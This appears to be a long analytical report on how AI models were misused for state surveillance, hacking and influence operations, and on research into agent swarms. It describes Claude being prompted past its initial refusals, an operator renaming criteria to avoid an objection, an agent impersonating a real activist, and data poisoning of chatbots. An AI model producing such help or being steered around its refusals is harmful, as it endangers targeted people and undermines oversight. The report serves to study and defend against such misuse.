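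In an interview for *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, argued that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He is right about the groups, since China and Iran were watching these communities long before language models existed. But governments could now also investigate individuals whom analysts previously had no time for. The religious-affairs desk compiled files on private citizens as well as cardinals. That is consistent with broader targeting, but Anthropic doesn't say whom the earlier teams investigated, so we can't tell whether the range of targets grew.

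### Talking to targets

In the clearest case of a model helping with conversations, an operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted informants who could report on Uyghur fighters in Syria's new army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and the Chinese government designates these fighters' units as terrorist.

The operator used separate software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then linked identities across platforms and profiled people who might be vulnerable because of money problems, separation from their families or disillusionment. The operator singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that these relatives can be used as leverage only with the help of security services inside China.

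The operator then contacted people in Syria who might have access to the units and offered them money for information. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator on what to say next. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary. Finally, it formatted the results, probably so that a case officer could take over.

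Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to inform. The case is good evidence that someone who speaks no Arabic can keep up a deceptive conversation in a regional dialect, but it provides little evidence about whether such recruitment works.

### A hacktivist's search engine

A private individual can now compile files on a political movement similar to those a state might keep. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50029 for the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations in the spring of 2026. *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (Euronews, 2026) and *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* (Loupia, 2026) identify the targets as organisations linked to the French far right.

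The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and used the attack to take control of at least four sites. Agents copied the 140,000 records with users' political opinions by repeatedly querying a search function that the campaign-management platform had left exposed. At a media outlet, the hacktivist planted a script that recorded details of thousands of readers' browsers, and used it to look for the editors' logins.

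The intrusions into at least 14 organisations yielded an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. The databases held records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data, and student applications, some from minors.

Claude then helped build the search engine. The software standardized phone and national identity numbers, matched records from different leaks and ranked the results. The hacktivist loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system, and published it on the dark web. Anyone who found the site could look people up by name, whereas a state that compiles such files usually keeps them to itself.

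Search engines for stolen data existed before the hacktivist's. Hue (2026), in *Vos données personnelles accessibles en deux clics*, reports that the French ones, called "lookups", draw on large recent leaks, cover millions of people and are becoming easier to reach on the ordinary internet. The hacktivist's version was unusual because it combined earlier leaks with newly stolen political records.

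*Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026) appears to describe the same campaign. Paquette reports that the attacker also used at least one Chinese AI model to extract and sort the data, so Anthropic probably saw only part of the work. Anthropic describes a single operator, but Paquette leaves open whether the attacker was one person or a team. If several people did the work, AI contributed less than Anthropic's account implies.

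According to Paquette, the targets included members of a training institute, regulars on a discussion forum and subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*. People subscribe to magazines for many reasons, including to monitor opponents, so a search engine that treats every subscriber as a supporter will expose some people for views they don't hold.

### Where lawful surveillance ends

Police can lawfully intercept calls, and journalists and academics study political movements from public sources. To tell this work from misuse, it helps to ask who authorised it, whether the law required a court order or similar process, and whether the operator chose people because of their beliefs.

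| Case | Who was behind it | Legal process | Chosen for beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali (GTG-50027) | Consultant for state intelligence | Court order required for some records, but the design avoids it | Any phone number can be searched |
| Iranian units (GTG-34007) | Units linked to security agencies | Not reported | Yes, opposition accounts |
| Religious-affairs desk (GTG-14020) | Government-aligned operator in China | Not reported | Yes, religion |
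| Police and state security (GTG-14021) | Users linked to Chinese local security organs | Not reported | Yes, dissidents and petitioners |
| Recruitment in Syria (GTG-14010) | Possibly a contractor for Chinese state security | Not reported | Partly |
| Commercial platform (GTG-54009) | Private vendor, clients unknown | Not reported | Sorted by political leaning |
| Search engine (GTG-50029) | Lone hacktivist | None | Yes, political movement |

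Official authorisation alone is a weak test of misuse. The hacktivist had none, but a government may have approved most of the other operations. Legal process is a better test in Mali, where the consultant designed the work to avoid a legal limit. It is less useful where the law allows officials to track people for their religion or politics. The choice of targets is then the main reason to call the work misuse, but a government that regards those beliefs as a security threat will reject that reasoning.

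The Syrian case is the hardest to classify. Many states recruit informants inside armed groups, and an operation that targeted only the fighters would have looked much like ordinary espionage. But the same operator also planned to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad and flood platforms with complaints about them, which a military threat does not explain.

Asking how an operator chose the targets also doesn't help when a system collects data on everyone. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) describes a commercial system that monitors the locations of hundreds of millions of people using data bought from apps and advertisers. Its customers include Hungary's domestic intelligence service and El Salvador's national police. Such a system doesn't single anyone out until an officer runs a search, so the rules need to cover who may search, for whom and with whose permission. In Mali, the consultant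 removed the check at the search stage.

### What Claude refused and what it built

Claude refused some requests whose wording made their purpose clear. It would not help the operator in China with covert interrogation or with creating large numbers of fake personas, though it did help recruit informants in Syria. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda.

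Someone connected with a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people from delivering petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, and monitoring their movements and communications.

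Claude resisted requests for software less. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did not block many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance tools, and it mentions no refusals in its account of the Mali case. Such requests are hard to judge partly because a hospital and a secret police force can both use a searchable database, but this doesn't fully explain these two cases. Claude built a web interface for Arman from the system's source code, which probably showed that the files recorded people's beliefs. In Mali, the request to remove a warrant requirement was itself a warning sign.

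### Why the ban did not stop the Malian system

Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, but the effect depended on how the operator had been using Claude. An office that has Claude analyze new material every day loses that analysis when its account closes, at least until it finds another model. If an operator who speaks no Arabic is using Claude to translate a conversation, the translation stops partway through.

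Closing the Malian consultant's account ended Claude's help with further development but did not stop the surveillance. Although Claude had helped design and write the platform, the finished software ran on the customer's premises and used a local language model instead of Claude, so it did not depend on Anthropic's servers. Klein told Sabin that other operators have moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

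A ban can prevent more harm if it comes before the software is finished. Anthropic caught the S2T platform in its pilot stage and found no evidence that the later stages described in the vendor's brochure, such as infiltrating private chat groups, had been used against real people.

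## Producing and placing false news and fake voices

The Russian campaign to influence the 2016 US presidential election employed hundreds of people. They ran bots and fake accounts on several platforms from a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, according to Swed and Giemza's *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*. Language models soon raised the possibility of doing this work with fewer people. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early model, partly because it feared people would use it to write misleading news. It released the full version nine months later.

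*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) set out the most detailed early forecast. It predicted that models would make propaganda cheaper, attract new kinds of operators and give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda. It also predicted that campaigns would become harder to spot, because a model can word every post differently, whereas troll farms often reused the same text.

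The first company reports on real cases were less dramatic. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it had closed accounts linked to several covert campaigns, none of which had gained a significantly larger audience by using its services. According to Michigan Public (2024), all these campaigns mixed AI-written material with human work. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigation, said AI helped operators produce more material and translate it, but not with their main problem, getting it to people in a credible way.

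### Five stages of an operation

An influence operation has five stages, which often overlap. In planning, the operator chooses an audience and a message. In production, they turn the message into articles, posts, images or recordings. In the persona stage, they set up the invented or borrowed identities that appear to be speaking. In placement, they get the material in front of an audience, and in measurement, they or a paying client find out how well it did.

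Agents can do much of the office work involved in planning propaganda. Operators at three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude to write campaign plans, doctrine manuals and databases of targets, as well as organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic estimates that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office. But people still have to carry out such plans, and one of the three operations relied on dozens of activists to repackage material from the security services.

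Production has changed the most. A model can turn one news story into versions for several countries and political camps, and the software around it can store the results, convert them to video and schedule their publication. The same Iranian institutions worked in six languages and planned to cover 20.

Agents also make personas easier to invent and keep consistent. The operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human-rights reports. The operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. People still directed this work, whereas some researchers expect swarms of agents that largely run themselves.

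Placement has changed least, because an agent can publish a post or write to an editor but cannot give a new website loyal readers. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic solved this problem with Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up in 2017. The operator used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for the station. Some of the material also reached the national broadcaster, which provided airtime in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

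Operators can use AI to evaluate staff as well as to count views. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score the station's journalists against criteria and recommend whom to keep or dismiss. When Claude objected that the criteria rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

### How the Breakout Scale rates reach

In a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale to compare how far influence operations spread beyond their own accounts. AI companies now use it to rate the operations they disrupt. The examples below include two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, Dark Clark from Russia and Bogus Bylines from Iran.

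| Category | How far the operation spread | Examples given this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stayed within one community on one platform | Political posts in Kenya (GTG-54004) |
| 2 | It reached new communities on one platform, or appeared on several platforms without reaching outsiders | LKM's news sites (GTG-54002), Malaysian platform (GTG-84005), impersonated Iranian activist (GTG-84006) |
| 3 | It reached outsiders on several platforms | Fake news in Bangladesh (GTG-54006) |
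| 4 | Mainstream media carried it | Central African radio (GTG-04001), Bogus Bylines |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplified it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | None of the operations described here |

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category 1 or 2. A high rating does not mean that an operation changed anyone's mind, which is much harder to determine.

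Investigators also have to use judgment when they assign categories. Anthropic put the operation in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels. That sounds more like Category 2 under Nimmo's definitions. So a one-category difference between two operations is weak evidence that one did better than the other.

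### Large output, small audience

The 8,913 known articles from LKM, the French advertising agency, average roughly 127 per invented news site. LKM's system could turn one report into two articles with opposite political slants, add politics to a story that had none, or move a story to an unrelated country and drop its original context.

The sites credited articles to journalists who did not exist. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the material. The network took different political sides in different places, which suggests that clients were paying for coverage. Its 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo usually supported that country's government, particularly in its dispute with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in that conflict, but could not identify them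 and found no evidence of government direction.

The low engagement is weak evidence that this approach fails. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, and most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025. A real newspaper might also have few readers in its first months.

The developers of the Malaysian platform put more effort into choosing its audience. They used Claude to combine census data, election results and millions of voter records into profiles of all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with particular attention to disputes over race, religion and royalty. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to the platform, which also controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a news site called Malaysia Pulse. The site rewrote real Malaysian reporting and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned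 outlets without naming the source.

The operators used the platform to produce false intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused to help, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept pursuing the same goal.

Anthropic found no evidence that real communities took up the platform's messages. The millions of views on its dashboard are weak evidence of a real audience, since the platform could generate artificial views. The case shows that one company can build constituency-level targeting with an AI coding agent, but not that the targeting worked on voters.

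In Bangladesh, one person ran the operation through 29 Claude accounts. A custom program requested material in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The known output was at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. A second program scheduled YouTube videos well in advance.

The operator wanted livestreams that would convince rural supporters of the Awami League, including those who could not read well. The stories accused opponents of the party, which lost power in 2024, of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. Anthropic found no sign that the party directed or paid for the stories. The operation supports the forecast that models would bring in new operators, since a person with no organisation behind them produced a steady supply of false news, though they still had to find viewers for it.

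### Newsrooms that already had an audience

Anthropic banned four accounts whose users produced material for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, Russian state outlets that already had audiences. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Latin American readers and supplied material to a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a state outlet used Claude for headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

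The Moldovan material passed through a chain of outlets that repeated each other's stories. A reader who saw the same claim in three places might have thought three newsrooms had checked it, although all three versions came from one source. The former editor also spread invented and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

Anthropic did not give these accounts a Breakout rating. The outlets' wide reach came from their existing broadcasts and channels, and Anthropic could not tell how much of their output Claude had helped produce. One matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views. The outlets' total audience is much larger than the audience known to have seen AI-assisted material.

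Still, the Central African operation reached Category 4 through a single radio station that broadcast its material daily, while LKM's 70 websites reached Category 2. Claude made writing easier in both operations, but only the radio station had an audience before the operator started using AI.

### Imitating an activist to reach his contacts

One operation used private data to persuade people individually. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to the group's political front. At least four of the people involved worked for the front's media outlets.

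The operators told a shared AI agent to clone a real activist's personal Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn how he wrote, and the operators told it in Persian that it was now him. It then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted.

The operation used these conversations to collect information as well as to spread its message. The operators analysed 51,944 archived messages and compiled psychological and political profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also gathered data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to them. The impersonated accounts sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

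Readers of a fake news site reveal little about why a story did or didn't convince them. Someone who thinks they are talking to a trusted friend may explain their doubts, mention an arrest or name relatives, and an operator imitating that friend can use all of it in the next message. Imitating the friend and reading all the replies used to require a person, which limited how many people an operator could approach this way.

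The operation also produced public material using AI-generated avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians and spoke in Persian in support of the group's political programme. Its operators left the group's name out of early Instagram posts so that the posts would look like neutral news.

Anthropic rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale and could not confirm how much real engagement its public accounts attracted. The low rating is a poor measure of the harm to the activist's contacts, because the scale measures public spread and these conversations were private. Even if nobody changed their political views, dozens of people in a country that imprisons dissidents had secret files kept on them after confiding in someone they thought they knew.

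### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that worked through seemingly independent organisations or journalists. OpenAI named the Russian campaign Dark Clark, after an invented woman called Mia Clark. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the first campaign it had disrupted at that level.

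Mia Clark was the supposed head of the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Under her name, the operators hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the center. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that much of this was original research by the staff rather than AI-generated text.

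The rest of the campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

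The Category 5 rating came from a hoax in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, and a Polish outlet then covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry by people who professed support for Bandera.

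The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. The rating therefore describes how far the whole operation spread, not how much AI contributed. The Peruvian hoax depended on a fake email address, teachers who trusted it and an old dispute between Poles and Ukrainians, so a troll farm could have carried it out in 2016.

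This conclusion is limited because OpenAI can see only how its own models were used. Lautman reports that Politology, a Russian influence network that the operators often asked ChatGPT about, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody has established that the network ran Dark Clark, but the operators could have produced some of their material with another company's model. Any time they saved on writing reports could also have gone into producing more hoaxes.

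The reports are also an imperfect record of what happened. OpenAI found that the operators exaggerated some successes and took credit for events they had not caused. It confirmed that the articles about the Peruvian school event existed and that the politician responded to the story, but the claim that the operators' email prompted the event depends more on what they told their superiors.

AI probably contributed more to Bogus Bylines, the Iranian campaign, which OpenAI rated Category 4. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Small and medium-sized outlets published or republished almost 100 articles under these names between July 2025 and October 2026, about six or seven a month. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

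A single human writer could have produced that many articles, so the operators gained little from volume. The advantage was probably the quality of the English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. But not every placement required convincing an editor. One of the invented journalists posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in its community section, where anyone can publish without prior review.

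The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found the same pattern more widely. False stories in established outlets apparently reached more people than fake accounts did. It concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier. This fits Nimmo's 2024 point that distribution was the main obstacle.

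Some operators save even more effort by copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says users in Russia used ChatGPT to help promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's site were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong authors' names. ChatGPT wrote social media posts about the institute, but not the website. Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that at least three of the council's current and former experts appeared as affiliates, although none had heard of the institute. The names of real scholars made the institute more credible than newly generated articles could have.

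### Writing for AI models instead of readers

An operator who cannot attract human readers can try to reach them through a chatbot in two ways. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of web pages, so a claim that appears on thousands of pages may influence a future model's answers. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and base their answer on the pages they find. A single page can then be enough if it ranks highly, and the effect can begin as soon as the search engine has found it.

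Researchers have tested versions of the search-based method against automated fact-checkers. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that add false documents to the collection a system searches, and others that alter documents to make the system more likely to retrieve them. Because the attacker chose the evidence, the fact-checking model may reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong answer.

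The best-known suspected example on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of well over a hundred sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, or almost 10,000 a day, which is more than all the known articles on LKM's sites combined. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, so the group suggested that they might be intended for the software that collects pages for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

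NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller problem. In that study of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, sometimes to debunk it.

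The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. NewsGuard based every question on a claim that the network had promoted, and worded some as a person trying to produce propaganda would, so its result is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users receive false answers. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, said that chatbots only "occasionally" link to material from foreign information operations.

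Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots mostly cite the network when they have few other sources. If someone asks about a widely reported election, a chatbot can draw on thousands of reliable pages besides the network's, and it will probably use those. But the network's pages may be the only ones that mention an invented story, such as one about a secret laboratory in a small town, if no newspaper has denied it. On this view, the cause is a gap in the available information rather than successful manipulation of the model.

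This is a good objection to the idea that publishing millions of articles can change a chatbot's answers on any subject. It is weaker for new rumours, because an operator can create the gap by inventing something that nobody else has written about. The people most likely to ask a chatbot about the secret laboratory are those who have just heard the rumour and want to check it.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking chatbots about the same false claim before and after reliable outlets cover it. If a scarcity of reliable sources is the cause, chatbots should refer to the network much less often once better sources exist, and journalists could correct the chatbots' answers by publishing a clear denial. If the claim is in a model's training data, the model might keep repeating it whenever it answers without searching, and its developer would have to correct the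 model itself.

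## Swarms of agents and fabricated consensus

People directed most of the influence operations described so far. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article for the journal *Science*, warn that agents could run large groups of fake accounts themselves. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keep lasting identities and memories
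2. pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
3. adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies
4. need little human oversight
5. can work across several platforms.

An older botnet might post one slogan from a thousand accounts on a fixed schedule. In a swarm, one agent might pose as a nurse who complains about hospital waiting times, and another as a retired driver who replies with a similar story. Both would still have a record of the exchange a month later.

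Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, treat these properties as matters of degree and drop the requirement for several platforms. They describe four levels of AI-enabled operations. At the first, people use a model to write or translate messages, and at the second they run many distinct personas. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper calls speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

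### How close real operations have come

The nearest documented case is a commercial service described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). The service ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and used Claude to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The table compares this service with the Malaysian election platform and the operation that impersonated an Iranian activist.

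| Part of the definition | Commercial service | Malaysian platform | Impersonated activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity and memory | Consistent personas, memory not described | About 1,000 lasting accounts, memory not described | Yes, with shared memory files |
| Coordination with varied content | Yes | Partly, mostly to inflate likes and views | Yes |
| Real-time adaptation | Partly, it chose a reaction to each post | Not reported | Partly, it held live conversations |
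| Little human oversight | Partly | No, operators managed it through dashboards | No, a committee approved material |
| Several platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The commercial service engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. The operator was aiming for long-term engagement with moderate political views rather than viral content, and none of the service's content went viral. Anthropic does not report that the personas learned from their results, and describes this kind of system as semi-autonomous.

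The agent in the Iranian operation could keep producing material without a person directing each session, but Anthropic found that staff sent its work through correctors, managers and a committee. The staff may have wanted that control because an agent that improvises in a political group's name can embarrass the group.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues therefore expect mixed operations to appear before autonomous swarms do. In a mixed operation, a model writes many versions of a message, and real influencers, activists or journalists choose one, edit it and post it under their own names.

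The lack of a documented swarm is only weak evidence that none exists, because a successful one would look like a crowd of unconnected people. But the possibility that swarms have gone undetected is not evidence for the theory either.

### Why false agreement misleads people

According to *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the *Science* article, the main danger is the impression that "everyone is saying this", which can change people's beliefs even when they dispute the individual claims.

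Agreement is good evidence when people have reached it separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule for combining independent reports, which in terms of odds is

odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is how many times likelier that report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a resident hears that the town's tap water is contaminated and gives this a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. She then reads 100 posts about a strange taste, each 1.1 times as likely to appear if the water is contaminated as if it is safe. If the posts are independent reports, together they multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and the probability rises to 99.3%. If all 100 accounts are repeating one neighbour's report, it counts only once and the probability is 1.1%. If an operator would have published the posts whether or not the water was safe, they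 are not evidence and the probability stays at 1%. A resident who mistakes the operator's posts for independent reports will be almost certain that the water is contaminated, although the posts gave her no reason to change her estimate.

People tend to count how often a claim appears and pay little attention to how many original sources it has. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022) reviews research in which people did this even after researchers told them to look at the sources. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024) calls this an "illusion of consensus", but notes that corrections from AI fact-checkers work better when they cite several original sources, so people do not always ignore the number of sources.

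AI systems can make the same error. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of agents that read the same feed. When the groups decided by majority vote, they accepted rumours more than half the time. Adding a judge that could see the original material did not bring the rate below half. An assistant asked to summarise public opinion could therefore report a fabricated consensus as a finding.

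A suspicious reader can avoid being fooled, but only by giving real crowds less weight too. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that her water is contaminated. Contaminated water would certainly produce 100 complaints, and when the water is safe, an operator fakes 100 complaints 1% of the time. Seeing 100 complaints then raises her estimate to about 50%. More accounts would not raise it further if the operator can add them just as easily. If operators fake such crowds 10% of the time, her estimate reaches only about 9%, even when all the complaints are real. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt one another. Exposure also makes it easier to dismiss a genuine critic as a bot.

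### Five premises and their evidence

The argument that swarms threaten democracy depends on five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents can coordinate without human direction | Shown only in simulation |
| Agents can pass as people | Shown for single messages and some conversations, projected for whole communities |
| Agents can learn from engagement | Shown only in simulation |
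| Agents can stay for months | Shown for personas that people manage, projected for autonomous agents |
| False consensus moves opinion | Shown for how people weigh sources, projected for a swarm's effect on political views |

### Experiments on coordination

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a simulated social network of 50 agents. Ten of them had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of them opposed the candidate's views.

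The researchers tested the campaign agents in three settings without telling them how to coordinate, and ran each setting three times for 50 rounds. In one setting, the agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised setting, they met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared strategy.

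When the agents knew only their goal, 82% of their re-shares were of each other's posts. This rose to 96% when they also knew who their teammates were, and was 94% when they held planning meetings. An operator may therefore not need an elaborate command system, since giving the agents a list of teammates worked about as well as planning meetings.

On average, ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times in the least organised setting, 1.02 times when the campaign agents knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they also planned together. The number of comments barely changed, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience.

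These agents met only half of the second part of the swarm definition. They coordinated, but their posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents, with an average similarity score of about 0.9 compared with 0.6. Some of this similarity is natural when ten accounts promote one candidate, but this kind of pattern also exposes conventional botnets.

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, used a larger network of 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, and repeated each experiment ten times. In one version the malicious agents spread false news, and in another they promoted fraudulent sellers on a shopping site. Some groups had a leader that assigned tasks, while in others each agent watched its peers and decided how to help.

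The leaderless groups did more harm in both versions. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the groups' more varied behaviour. Agents with a leader tended to settle on the same tactics. However, shared planning had increased re-shares in the smaller experiment, so it remains unclear how much central direction helps a swarm.

Both experiments gave the agents working accounts and a ready audience. A real campaign also has to create accounts, keep them from being banned and find an audience. Anthropic tests how well its models can run influence campaigns, though still against simulated targets. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of unofficial notes on the company's April 2026 results, says that Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction and could not effectively manage networks of personas by itself.

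By September, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive, partly because the test now seems too easy to be a good measure of such models' capabilities. The fact that agents needed human direction in April is therefore weak evidence about what they can do now.

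### Passing as people, learning and staying

Models can already write individual messages that pass as human. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. The agent that impersonated the Iranian activist apparently passed as human in conversation too. But a community that sees hundreds of agents every day has many more chances to notice something odd, and no published case shows agents going undetected in those conditions.

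Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that models perform worse in many African languages than in English, and that a grammatical sentence can still reveal a misunderstanding of local politics. These weaknesses offer limited protection against disinformation, because moderation software is also weaker in those languages and an operator can hire a local speaker to correct the text.

The evidence that agents can learn from engagement comes mainly from simulations. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, malicious agents could see how many likes and reposts each post received, and they reviewed their tactics after acting. When the researchers put warning labels on all of the agents' posts halfway through, the agents wrote more new posts and worded them more carefully. The labels still slowed the spread of false news, but this was close to the best result labels could achieve, because no real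 platform could label every false post correctly.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could run millions of small tests to find the most effective messages. This would take an enormous audience. If 1% of readers share one version of a post and 1.2% share another, an operator would need about 43,500 readers for each version to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A million such tests would require about 87 billion views. If the better version doubled the sharing rate to 2%, about 2,400 readers per version would be enough, so a swarm could find large improvements much more easily than small ones. An operation with few real readers would learn very little from these tests.

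The seven invented journalists in the Iranian campaign Bogus Bylines published for more than a year, which shows that personas can last, but people were running them. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to settle into a community for long periods and gradually change its language, symbols and identity. Researchers would have to follow a community for months or years to test this projection.

### A simulated effect on opinion

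*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole campaign, from studying the audience to adjusting the message. Three of its authors also co-wrote the *Science* article. Each main experiment had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents, and the researchers compared 13 runs with matching runs that had no campaign.

The campaigns moved average opinion in the intended direction each time the researchers changed the goal. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 points more than without a campaign, on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more than without a campaign, and opinions about institutions became more divided.

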